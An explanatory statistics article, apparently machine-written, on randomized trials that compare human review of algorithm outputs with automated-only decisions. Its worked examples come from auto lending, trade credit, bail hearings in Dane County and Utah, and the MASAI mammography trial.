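# Randomized trials of human review against automated-only processing

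## What the trials compare

Banks, courts, hospitals and tax offices use algorithms to help make decisions about loans, pretrial release, mammograms and tax inspections, and most keep a person somewhere in the process. In *human review*, a person examines an algorithm's output on a case and can change the decision before it takes effect. In *automated-only processing*, the output becomes the decision without a person examining the case. A randomized trial of human review randomly assigns which cases, days, reviewers or sites get the review, and then compares the outcomes. Few trials have a truly automated-only arm, so a reader first needs to establish exactly what was randomized and what people continued to do in both arms.

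In 2013, a large American auto lender introduced a system that could make lending decisions without an underwriter, but kept its human underwriters as well. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) report in *Rise of the Machines* that each application had a 50% chance of going to the system and otherwise went to a person. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications this way, which resulted in about 140,000 loans.

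Nobody can know what an underwriter would have offered on a file that was processed automatically. But the two groups of files differ only by chance, and with about a million files in each, chance has little effect. So if their outcomes differ, the cause is the *pathway*, which is the whole route a case takes from input to decision, including every algorithm and person on it. The *pathway effect* is the difference in outcomes between cases assigned to one pathway and cases assigned to another.

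This randomized experiment tests the effect of replacing underwriters with a machine. The underwriters did the underwriting themselves rather than checking the machine's offers, so the experiment has an automated-only arm but no human review in the sense above.

### Four pathways

A trial can contain any of these:

1. Human alone. A person decides without seeing an algorithm's output.
2. Human review. A person sees the output and makes the final decision.
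3. Automated-only. The output is the decision.
4. Selective referral. The algorithm settles some cases and sends the others to a person.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical framework that covers human-alone, human-with-AI and AI-alone systems, which match the first three entries. Selective referral needs its own entry because many organizations lack the resources to review everything, and because its results depend heavily on how well the algorithm picks the cases to refer.

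To measure what the reviewer adds, a trial has to compare human review with automated-only processing. Comparing human review with a human working alone measures what the *algorithm* adds, and the algorithm can improve people's decisions even when the reviewer makes the algorithm's decisions worse. Suppose people working alone get 10% of cases wrong, people who see the algorithm's output get 8% wrong, and the algorithm by itself gets 6% wrong. A trial of the first two pathways would find that people do better with the algorithm, which might be reported as a success for AI with human oversight, even though adding the reviewer raises the algorithm's error rate from 6% to 8%.

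### What chance usually assigns

Trials described as tests of "AI with human oversight" mostly randomize whether the human sees the algorithm's output, or how many humans review each case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, collected 274 trials of algorithm assistance, mainly from papers published since January 2023. Of these, 68 took place in real-world settings and the rest in laboratories or with invented cases. Wang and Baiocchi excluded algorithms that replace the human, so a human had the final say in all 274 trials, and the collection can't show how rare automated-only arms are. It does show how much research there is on algorithm assistance.

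A bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether giving a judge the Public Safety Assessment changed the judge's decisions. The assessment is a risk score that a formula turns into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature without a deposit. The trial randomized whether the judge received it at each hearing. In the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse, the judge departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 hearings where it was hidden and in 24.5% of the 948 where it was shown. Seeing the recommendation changed some decisions, but not many, and the judge's error rate did not change detectably. Because the judge decided every case in both arms, the trial did not directly test whether the judge improves on the formula.

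Mammography trials tend to vary the number of readers. Many screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two people independently read the same mammogram. Disagreements may then go to a consensus conference or an arbitrator, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to a pathway where software sorted the images into those for one radiologist and those for two, and also gave the radiologists detection support. At least one radiologist read every image. The study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", Gommers said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times'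 *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

Pooling such trials produces results that are hard to interpret. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, two studies that did not randomize women between arms. ScreenTrustCAD tested software in place of one of two radiologists, while AI-STREAM provided software support in a single-reader programme. The pooled ratio of cancer detection was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55). The review advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

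Trials that randomize the human's power over the output come closer to comparing human review with automated-only processing. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores. They added a slider to its platform that let lenders incorporate their own judgement into the score, and gave it to a random half of the lenders. Lenders in both halves still made the credit decisions, so this trial also lacked an automated-only arm.

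| What chance assigns | What stays fixed | What the result says about human review |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter or machine decides (Jansen and colleagues) | The lender and its pool of applications | Nothing direct: it measures replacement, since the underwriters did not review the machine's output |
| Judge sees the recommendation or does not (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | The judge decides every case | What advice adds to a judge; what the judge adds to the formula only by inference |
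| Lender can adjust the score or cannot (Costello and colleagues) | The underlying score; a lender makes the credit decision | What discretion over the score adds |
| Software picks one or two readers, or two always read (Gommers and colleagues) | At least one radiologist reads every image | Whether a programme can drop one of two readers on low-risk images while giving readers software support |
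| A person reviews the output or nobody does | The algorithm and its settings | The effect of human review itself |

### Why logs of past decisions are not enough

An organization that already reviews some of its cases can use its log to compare how often reviewed and unreviewed decisions turned out wrong, so it may wonder why it needs a trial.

The trouble is that reviewed cases are usually the difficult ones. Take an invented benefits office with 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 are easy and 2,000 hard. The algorithm alone gets 2% of easy claims and 30% of hard claims wrong. With human review the error rates fall to 1% and 20%, so review helps on both sorts of claim. The office, sensibly, sends only the hard claims to its staff. Its log will then show an error rate of 20% for reviewed claims and 2% for unreviewed ones, and a manager who trusts the log will conclude that the reviewers are a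 disaster. The gap breaks down like this:

$$\underbrace{20\%-2\%}_{\text{gap in the log}}=\underbrace{(20\%-30\%)}_{\text{effect of review}}+\underbrace{(30\%-2\%)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

Review lowers the error rate of the claims it covers by 10 points, but those claims are also harder, which raises their error rate by 28 points and hides the benefit. Statistical adjustment can sometimes separate the two effects, if the log records everything that influenced which claims were reviewed and if some similar claims were reviewed while others were not. Here, reviewers saw all of the hard claims and none of the easy ones, so there are no similar claims to compare.

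Now let a coin decide. Each arm gets 5,000 claims, about 4,000 easy and 1,000 hard. The review arm makes 40 errors on the easy claims and 200 on the hard ones, which is 4.8%. The automated-only arm makes 80 and 300, or 7.6%. The mix of claims is the same on both sides, the difficulty term is zero up to luck, and the remaining 2.8 points are the pathway effect. The office did not have to know which claims were hard, or even have a definition of "hard". (Tax authorities use chance in a related way in the *random audit*, a full human check of a case picked by chance, not by its risk score.)

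Logs have another defect, which randomization only partly repairs. The decision often determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court that imposes cash bail never learns how the arrestee would have behaved without it. This is the *selective labels problem*. Suppose a bail decision counts as wrong if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, or imposes bail on someone who would not have. The court can count the wrongful releases. The needless bail orders it can only write as a subtraction:

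$$P(\text{bail, would behave})=P(\text{would behave})-P(\text{released, behaves})$$

The first term on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it equal in both arms, apart from chance, so it cancels when an analyst subtracts one arm's error rate from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this to measure the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation, even though neither rate can be known on its own.

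The cancellation is incomplete when the formula decides alone. In 89 of the 943 hearings without the recommendation, the judge imposed bail where the formula would have released the person, and nobody can say how those people would have behaved if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore give only a range for the formula alone. They still find that it would have made significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, with a tendency towards needless bail. This is decent evidence in favour of the judge, but it covers one county and one formula, and it comes from a calculation because the court never ran an automated-only pathway.

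### When cases leave their assigned path

Offices don't always follow the random assignment. When reviewers fall ill or queues build up, some claims assigned to human review go out with the algorithm's output unchanged. An *intention-to-treat analysis* counts each case in the arm it was assigned to, regardless of how it was processed.

Counting claims by assignment measures what the office gains from assigning claims to this staff, with this workload, though it can look perverse to include claims that nobody reviewed in the review arm. Suppose the staff in the benefits office run short of time and skip 500 of their 1,000 hard claims. Counted by assignment, the review arm now makes 290 errors in 5,000 claims (5.8%), against 7.6% for automated-only, so the effect shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.8. An analyst who instead moves the skipped claims to the automated side will compare 140 errors in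 4,500 claims (3.1%) with 530 in 5,500 (9.6%), a gap of 6.5 points. That is more than double the effect when staff review every claim assigned to them, because the skipped claims were hard ones and moving them brings back the difference in difficulty that random assignment had removed.

### Recall, interval cancers and non-inferiority

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from breast screening, and a large English trial will add to it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its planned size at nearly 700,000 women over three years. In this field, *recall* means calling a screened woman back for further tests. Most recalls turn out to be false alarms, which cause anxiety and sometimes lead to unnecessary procedures. An *interval cancer* is a cancer diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled screen. Some of these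 tumours were visible on the earlier image and some grew afterwards, so the interval cancer rate is an imperfect measure of missed cancers, but it is available years before any data on deaths.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports interim results of a 2.0% recall rate and 5.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the ordinary double-reading arm of MASAI. Gommers and colleagues later counted 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 in that arm.

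Organizations often run these trials hoping to reduce human work, in which case they only need to know that the new pathway isn't much worse than the old one. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish this, because a small trial can miss even a large difference. In a *non-inferiority* trial, the designers set a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening they would tolerate. The trial succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

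MASAI's margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with the software than without it, a ratio of 1.20. The observed rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the margin, so the trial met its own criterion for success. With a margin of 15%, it would have failed on the same data. The Straits Times reported a rate "about 12 per cent lower", which correctly describes the women in the trial, but the interval includes both no difference and an increase of 18%.

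Intention-to-treat analysis can mislead in a non-inferiority trial, because skipped reviews make the two arms more alike and so favor a finding of non-inferiority. If the benefits office tested whether it could drop review, and its staff had quietly stopped reviewing most claims, automated-only processing would look no worse than "human review" because both arms were getting nearly the same thing. The obvious safeguard is to record how many assigned reviews actually took place.

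## What random assignment measures, and what it does not

Every case in a trial has two possible results, one for each pathway. A benefit claim might end in a wrongful refusal if the algorithm's output stands and in a correct payment if a person reviews it, or the other way round. Statisticians call these the claim's *potential outcomes*, and, as with the auto loans, only one of them happens.

The pathway effect compares the averages of the two. Let $W_j(\text{auto})$ equal 1 if case $j$ would end in a wrong decision under automated-only processing and 0 if it wouldn't, and define $W_j(\text{review})$ in the same way for human review. The pathway effect on errors is then

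$$E[W(\text{auto})]-E[W(\text{review})]$$

where $E$ is the average over every case in the trial. Because of random assignment, each arm's own error rate is a good estimate of one of these averages. A positive difference means that review reduces errors on balance. Some cases may still have come out worse because of it.

### Corrections and new mistakes

The algorithm has an error rate of $e$, which reviewers change in two ways. They correct a share $c$ of its wrong outputs, called *error capture*, and they change a share $i$ of its correct outputs to wrong ones, called *introduced errors*.

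The error rate in the automated-only arm is simply $e$. The review arm has errors from two sources: the algorithm's mistakes that reviewers miss, $e(1-c)$, and the correct outputs that they spoil, $(1-e)i$. Subtracting gives

$$e-\big[e(1-c)+(1-e)i\big]=e\,c-(1-e)\,i$$

In a hypothetical trial with 10,000 cases per arm, the algorithm gets 400 cases wrong in each arm (in a real trial, the numbers would differ a little by chance). The table shows three possible teams of reviewers for the review arm.

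| Team | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Error capture $c$ | Rate of introduced errors $i$ | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 400 | 48 of 9,600 | 30% | 0.5% | 328 |
| B | 72 of 400 | 0 of 9,600 | 18% | 0% | 328 |
| C | 264 of 400 | 192 of 9,600 | 66% | 2% | 328 |

Each team leaves 72 fewer errors than the automated-only arm, an effect of 0.72 percentage points. This difference is the number of errors reviewers caught minus the number they introduced, so it can't give error capture on its own. Because reviewers can't introduce fewer than zero errors, they must have caught at least 72 of the 400, or 18%. Any capture rate from 18% to 100% is consistent with the result.

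A manager would want to know which team she has. Team B lets most of the algorithm's mistakes through and should probably intervene more. Team C catches most of them, but its reviewers also changed correct decisions to wrong ones for 192 people.

The teams also come apart when the algorithm changes. Suppose a new version makes 200 errors per 10,000 cases and the reviewers' two rates stay as they were. Team A now catches 60 errors and introduces 49, a net gain of 11. Team B's net gain is 36. Team C catches 132 and introduces 196, so review adds 64 errors. In general, review reduces errors only if

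$$\frac{c}{i}>\frac{1-e}{e}$$

At an error rate of 4%, review reduces total errors only if the share of errors reviewers catch is more than 24 times the share of correct outputs they spoil. At 2%, it has to be more than 49 times as high, because there are more correct outputs for each error. Team C's ratio is 33, which is high enough at 4% but not at 2%.

### What to record

To separate the two rates, an organization has to log the algorithm's output on every case in both arms, before any reviewer sees it. This is easy in the automated-only arm, where the output is the decision. In the review arm, if the software stores only the final decision, there will be no record of whether the reviewer changed the algorithm's output.

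The organization also has to establish the right answer independently of the decision. For benefit claims, staff can re-check cases in full without knowing which trial arm a case was in, the algorithm's output or the decision. Appeals are inadequate for this purpose because people appeal against wrongful refusals but rarely against payments they shouldn't have received.

Those staff don't need to re-check everything. For Team A, they could examine all 168 decisions that the reviewers changed, finding 120 corrections and 48 introduced errors, and then check a random 1,000 of the 9,832 unchanged decisions. About 28 of these should be wrong, which scales up to roughly 280 missed errors, so error capture is 120 out of roughly 400.

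If the checkers can examine every case, the log also allows a more precise estimate of the net effect. Comparing the two arms would put Team A's gain at 72 fewer errors, give or take about 52, because one arm may get harder cases by chance. Comparing the automated output with the final decision for each case in the review arm, as paired designs do, reduces that margin to about 25.

### When an automated-only arm is still necessary

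With a good log and an independent check, the analyst knows what the algorithm would have decided on each reviewed case and whether it would have been right. The review arm therefore seems to contain its own control group, which raises the question of why any case should be processed without human review.

Logs and re-checks can't show whether applicants whom reviewers turned down would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. In an automated-only arm, everyone the algorithm approves gets a loan, so researchers can observe repayment even among applicants whom reviewers would have turned down.

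The other reason is that review changes more than the decision. A claim that the software would settle in seconds may wait two weeks for a reviewer, and the claimant may borrow money or give up in the meantime. Reviewing also takes staff time away from other work. Claimants who expect a person to read their file may document it more carefully. The log records what the algorithm would have decided, but it can't record how people would have behaved if that decision had reached them at once. The formula above counts wrong decisions but none of these effects.

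### Comparing a judge with a formula that never decides

A trial sometimes cannot include an automated-only arm, for instance because the law requires a human decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) show how much an analyst can still learn when a trial randomizes only whether the human sees the recommendation. They apply their framework to the Dane County bail trial, which they helped to run.

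Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the court assigned cases. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors couldn't choose which arm a case went into. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave the judge a printout of it only if the case number was even.

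The printout contained scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age used to produce them. In both arms, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and how long they had lived in the area.

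For each hearing, the analyst needs three facts: what the formula recommended, what the judge decided, and how the person behaved afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues call a release followed by a crime a false negative, and a needless bail order a false positive. (The decision isn't quite the same as what happens to the person, since some people pay the bail and others stay in jail on a different hold.)

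The unknown share of people who would behave if released is the same, apart from chance, whether or not the judge sees the recommendation, so it cancels out when we compare the two arms. If one arm has more people whom the judge released and who behaved, it must therefore have fewer needless bail orders by the same amount.

For example, in the preliminary counts from Imai and colleagues, the judge released 705 people in each arm. Without the recommendation, there were 943 hearings, and 211 of the people released committed a new crime while 494 didn't. With it, there were 948 hearings, and the figures were 202 and 503. False negatives therefore fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of hearings, or by 1.1 points. The share of hearings that led to release and no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. The total error rate fell by 1.7 points (calculated from unrounded figures),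 with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5.

To see what human review adds, the relevant comparison is between a judge who sees the formula's recommendation and the recommendation alone. The 948 hearings with a printout fall into four groups, based on counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| Formula recommends | Judge decides | Hearings | What the court can learn |
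|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 543 | Judge and formula are right or wrong together |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 173 | Judge and formula are right or wrong together |
| Cash bail | Release | 162 | The person's behaviour shows which was right |
| Release | Cash bail | 70 | Nobody sees how the person would have behaved |

The 716 hearings where the judge and the algorithm agree drop out of the comparison, even though nobody knows how many of the 173 agreed bail orders were necessary. Each of the judge's 162 lenient overrides counts as a captured error if the person behaved and an introduced error if not. The result is a range because the 70 harsh overrides can't be scored this way: nobody observed how those people would have behaved under the more lenient decision.

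Suppose, to invent a figure, that 50 of the 162 people released against the formula's advice committed a new crime. The formula would have been right about those 50 and wrong about the other 112, which is 62 more errors than the judge made. If none of the 70 people detained against its advice would have committed a new crime, the formula would make 8 fewer errors than the judge overall. If all 70 would have, it would make 132 more. The formula alone would therefore be between 0.8 percentage points better and 13.9 percentage points worse than the judge.

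The width of that range is twice the share of harsh overrides, or 14.8 points here. When harsh overrides are rare, the range is narrow and can exclude zero. The second arm can narrow it further. People whom the formula would release are alike in both arms, so data from the arm with more information about their behaviour can replace what is missing in the other. The judge released 89% of them with the printout and 85% without it.

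### What the framework assumes

Random assignment guarantees some of what the calculation needs, including that every case had a real chance of landing in either arm. Researchers also do not have to know everything the judge knew, which is a large advantage in a courtroom, where nobody codes what the lawyers say.

The calculation also requires that the recommendation affects the person's later conduct only through the choice between release and bail. This should hold if the arrestee doesn't know whether the judge saw the printout, which Ben-Michael and colleagues call a *single-blinded* design. The blinding was imperfect in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report, reports that the prosecuting and defence lawyers also had access to the assessment. PBS Wisconsin describes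 a hearing in which the court official announced that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

Hearing this sentence is unlikely to change whether many people turn up in court. Release conditions are a more serious worry. The formula's recommendation covered the level of supervision as well as bail, and the judge could order monitoring or drug tests. If the printout led the judge to supervise released people differently, "release" meant different things in the two arms, and the cancellation no longer holds exactly. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it for later work.

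The calculation also requires that what a judge sees in one hearing doesn't affect decisions in the next. The researchers analyse only each person's first arrest, which prevents a person's earlier case from influencing a later one. But a judge could still learn the formula's patterns through repeated exposure.

### What the bail trial found

The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge released almost exactly the same share of people in both arms, but the recommendation changed decisions in both directions. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed bail in 43% of hearings without the printout and 52% with it. When the recommendation was release, bail fell from 15% to 11% with the printout. These changes offset each other in the overall release rate, just as the errors that reviewers catch and the errors they introduce offset each other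 in an overall error rate.

The judge's error rate didn't change detectably. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for arrestees' characteristics and describe their estimates as relatively precise. But the interval from the raw subtraction above, which makes no such adjustment, includes an improvement that a court would care about, so "no large effect" is a safer reading than "no effect".

The formula did worse than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime. For new crime, its total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's among non-white arrestees but not across all arrestees. Because the formula tends towards needless bail, the comparison depends heavily on how bad a needless bail order is relative to a release followed by a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied this ratio from 0.01 to 100. When needless bail is treated as at least 1.78 times as bad, the data favour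 the judge without the printout over the formula alone. At lower ratios, the data favour neither.

Analysts can use the same data to test any rule they can compute afterwards, including one no court has used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the assessment's inputs to Llama3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Its choices would have led to more needless bail than the judge's. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since the model is several generations old and was not given the police account of the arrest.

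Ben-Michael and colleagues call their results an illustration of the method, not the trial's final analysis. The final report, which Griffin and colleagues summarize, is consistent with their results about the judge. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, release on a signature fell from 58% without the assessment to 45% with it, so the advice had some influence. But 28% of people in the assessment arm committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other arm, and there were no significant differences in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness. Dyevre (2026) similarly concludes in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

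Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores may have been poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and bail itself may have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if given bail.

If the second explanation is right, crime rates are very insensitive to the judge's accuracy. Suppose the recommendation moved one hearing in ten from release to bail, and this kept 5% of those people from committing a new crime. The rate of new crime would fall by half a percentage point, which a trial of this size could not detect. Similar crime rates in the two arms therefore don't show that the decisions were equally good.

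### Would bail have made a difference?

The definition of error in Ben-Michael and colleagues ignores this issue. It counts bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released, even if that person would commit one after paying bail too. The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, which came out in a journal in 2023, instead sorts people by how they would behave under *both* decisions. Statisticians call such groups *principal strata*:

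- *Safe* people would behave either way.
- *Preventable* cases would misbehave only if released.
- *Risky* people would misbehave either way.

Good advice should lead a judge to detain more of the preventable cases and release more of the safe ones. Nobody can see which group a person belongs to, because that would require knowing how the same person would behave both if detained and if released, so the analysis needs stronger assumptions. Imai and colleagues assume that detention never makes misconduct more likely. Under that assumption, they can identify the direction of the effect in each group but not its size. To estimate the size, they also assume that researchers observe everything that influences both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour.

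This last assumption is doubtful in Dane County because the data don't include what lawyers told the judge about jobs and families. Imai and colleagues test how much their estimates change if the assumption fails. They report suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards risky men. The data include only 400 women, so this is still a hypothesis for another trial to test.

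The stronger assumption is more plausible in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests in four counties there, where chance again determined whether judges received the assessment. Judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. If those files contain everything that matters, the analyst can compare people with similar files who received different decisions and estimate a single figure for the formula alone instead of a range. This method requires that judges treated similar people differently for reasons unrelated to their risk.

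Utah judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the assessment and 46.1% with it, compared with 9.4% and 7.4% in Dane County. The same simple arithmetic that gave a range of about 15 points in Dane County gives one of roughly 90 points in Utah, which would be of little use. The Utah judges were also harsher than the formula, while the Dane County judge was more lenient, so the finding that the formula alone would produce more needless bail may not hold in Utah.

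## Comparing human and automated decisions in lending and child protection

In the auto lender's experiment, which has a true automated-only arm, automated lending decisions made more money than the underwriters' decisions. In two other field experiments, one with suppliers who sell on credit and one in child protection, outcomes improved when people could combine an algorithm's output with their own knowledge. These results are compatible because the experiments randomized different things, and the people in them had different information and different reasons to use it.

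### How the auto lender assigned its applications

The lender buys loans from car dealers and never meets the borrowers. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) describe the process in *Human vs. Machine*, an early draft of the study. A car buyer agrees on a price with a dealer, who sends the credit application to several finance companies at once. Each interested company submits a bid, and the dealer picks the best one. This lender usually competes with three to ten others. Its borrowers are risky. They pay 19.3% interest on average, and nearly one in four defaults.

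When an application was randomly assigned to an underwriter, she decided whether to bid, what interest rate to ask for, and how far below face value to buy the loan. She followed company guidelines on credit scores, income, employment and the car, and dealers sometimes told her more about the borrower. In the other arm, the automated system made these decisions without an underwriter. In both arms, the lender then verified the borrower's details before paying the dealer, and could renegotiate the price if they failed verification. The bid in the automated arm was therefore automated-only, but the later check may not have been.

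Jansen and colleagues measure profit as the present value of what the lender receives on a loan, minus what it paid for the loan, as a share of what it paid. The underwriters' loans earned 26.4% on this measure and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, which is the 10.2% improvement the researchers report. The default rate was 23.5% on the underwriters' loans and 1.6 points lower on the machine's, a relative drop of 6.8%. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated part of the profit. The profit gap was still 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans that needed no estimate.

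Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so the result isn't obviously good for borrowers, even though it is good for the lender. Higher rates can't explain all of the extra profit, because the machine's loans also defaulted less often.

### Random applications, selected loans

Random assignment made the two groups of applications alike, but profit and default rates can be measured only for the 7% of applications that became loans. Each pathway chose which applications to bid on and at what price, then won some auctions and lost others. The machine's loans and the underwriters' loans are therefore different portfolios, and the 2.7-point gap between them doesn't measure how much the machine would have improved a given loan. Adjusting for credit scores, loan size and other recorded characteristics leaves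 a gap of about 2.4 points, but this can't account for anything the dealer told the underwriter on the phone.

The lender mostly cares about profit per application, which also depends on how many applications turn into loans. The draft reports roughly equal numbers of loans from the two arms. If each arm also received the same number of applications, more profit per loan means more profit per application. According to a footnote in the draft, however, managers sent more applications to the machine near the end of the period, as their confidence in it grew. Jansen and colleagues compare loans made in the same month, which solves this problem if the lender still assigned applications at random within each month.

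In her 2021 discussion of Jansen and colleagues, Sasha Indarte of the Wharton School raised a related concern about whether the two arms started out alike. She asked for the characteristics of rejected applicants and more detail on how the lender randomized. Failing that, she suggested checking whether the arms are balanced on things that shouldn't affect underwriting, such as the day of the week an application arrived. These requests are reasonable because the lender ran the randomization and the researchers received data only on the loans.

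### Did the underwriters have the wrong incentives?

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is an *agency conflict*, meaning that the underwriters' interests differ from their employer's. According to Indarte, underwriters earned about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Per-contract pay gives underwriters a reason to win auctions, and the easiest way to win is to offer a low interest rate.

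The lender's rules provide a test. To lend a risky borrower more than 125% of the car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made the bid less competitive. An underwriter who wanted to win would therefore prefer risky borrowers who wanted just under 125%, because she could still bid low.

The data fit this prediction well. The underwriters' loans cluster at the cutoff, and the borrowers there have weaker credit scores, more debt relative to their income and more past bankruptcies. The underwriters also undercut the machine's interest rate by an additional 0.27 points just below the cutoff. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters'. The limits of human reasoning do not easily explain this pattern, because a loan at 124% is no harder to analyse than one at 126%.

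Gaming the cutoff probably explains only a small part of the overall gap. The machine's profit advantage is 7.5 points just below 125%, and still 2.3 points among the other loans in the same comparison. Underwriters may bid too low everywhere, which would fit their lower interest rates. They should then also win more auctions, yet the two arms produced about the same number of loans, perhaps because the machine bid on more applications and won a smaller share of them. Data on all the bids would settle this, but the researchers didn't have the rejected applications.

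The second explanation is complexity. A loan counts as complex if a statistical model's prediction of default is likely to be far off. In the published version, Jansen and colleagues report that underwriters and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. In the early draft, the machine's advantage was 5.5 points among borrowers with a below-median credit score, above-median debt relative to income and a past bankruptcy. Jansen and colleagues take this as a sign that people struggle to weigh dozens of variables at once.

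Indarte points out that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, so the complexity result could be more evidence of bad incentives. She proposes checking whether the clustering below 125% is stronger among complex loans and whether the underwriters beat the machine at maximizing their own pay. She also considers whether cautious underwriters chose safer loans with lower returns, but the higher default rate on their loans makes this unlikely. She asks whether the machine would do as well in small-business lending, where more of the relevant information is hard to record.

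The two explanations call for different remedies. If incentives are the problem, the lender might get much of the machine's advantage just by paying its underwriters differently. Human review of the machine's bids would also be a concern, since a reviewer who earns $41 per contract has the same reason to lower the price. If complexity is the problem, changing how underwriters are paid won't help, and sending the hardest applications to a person could be a mistake.

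### Letting lenders adjust the machine's credit limit

The lenders in the experiment by Costello and colleagues were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. They subscribed to a service that uses a neural network to predict whether each customer will pay on time. The service turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. A random half of the 428 lenders received a slider that started at the recommended limit. They could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive", or leave it alone.

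The company also emailed these lenders, offered them a webinar and put a banner on their home page, all to encourage them to use private information about their customers. The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. The treatment therefore combined a new tool with this encouragement.

The experiment compares more discretion with less, because lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation. Before the experiment, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average in both groups. But most lenders used the company's credit report to document their loan approvals, and some employers allowed no departure from it. Moving the slider changed the limit on the report, so lenders could use their own judgement and still have the right paperwork.

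The software didn't save the slider's position, so Costello and colleagues had to infer its use from the amounts lent. After the launch, the average departure from the recommended limit grew by about 18 percentage points more in the slider group. Total lending didn't change detectably. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and they shifted credit towards customers with lower scores.

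Costello and colleagues report a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults for the slider group over the next two months, whereas this shift should have led to more late payments if the lenders had been following hunches. The group also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, and its customers' scores from an outside credit bureau rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale. "Default" here means that the customer missed the due date and the debt became up to 30 days late, which is much milder than a default in auto lending.

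The improvement came mainly from customers about whom little public information exists, namely private companies without a Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. Among publicly traded companies, and private ones with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference to late payment, perhaps because the model already used most of the public information about them. A supplier who talks to a customer every week may hear things that aren't in the model's data, such as a rumour that the customer has lost its biggest client.

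Discretion seems to have increased both late payments and the share of debts sent to collection among customers with many competing suppliers, although the late-payment estimate is imprecise. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly took on more risk to win sales. The slider group's orders grew by an estimated 68% more, but the standard error is almost half as large as the estimate, and the data don't show which customers placed the orders. If they are right, judging decisions by late payments alone would count some profitable ones as errors.

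These results warrant caution. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers didn't register an analysis plan in advance, so they could have chosen the subgroups after seeing the data. They respond that established theories of lending guided their choice. They also ran an automated search for subgroups, which picked out similar customers, but the search was based on how much lenders departed from the recommendation, not on who paid on time. Costello sits on the scoring company's advisory board.

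### Why replacing a model and adjusting it give different results

People can make more errors than a model on average and still improve its decisions. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 credit decisions wrong: 6 of the 90 ordinary ones, and 4 of the 10 that concern companies with almost no public record. A loan officer who knows these companies personally gets only 2 of those 10 wrong, but she is less consistent on the ordinary cases and gets 9 of them wrong. If she replaces the model, errors rise from 10 to 11. If she decides only the 10 cases with almost no public record and the model decides the rest, errors fall to 8.

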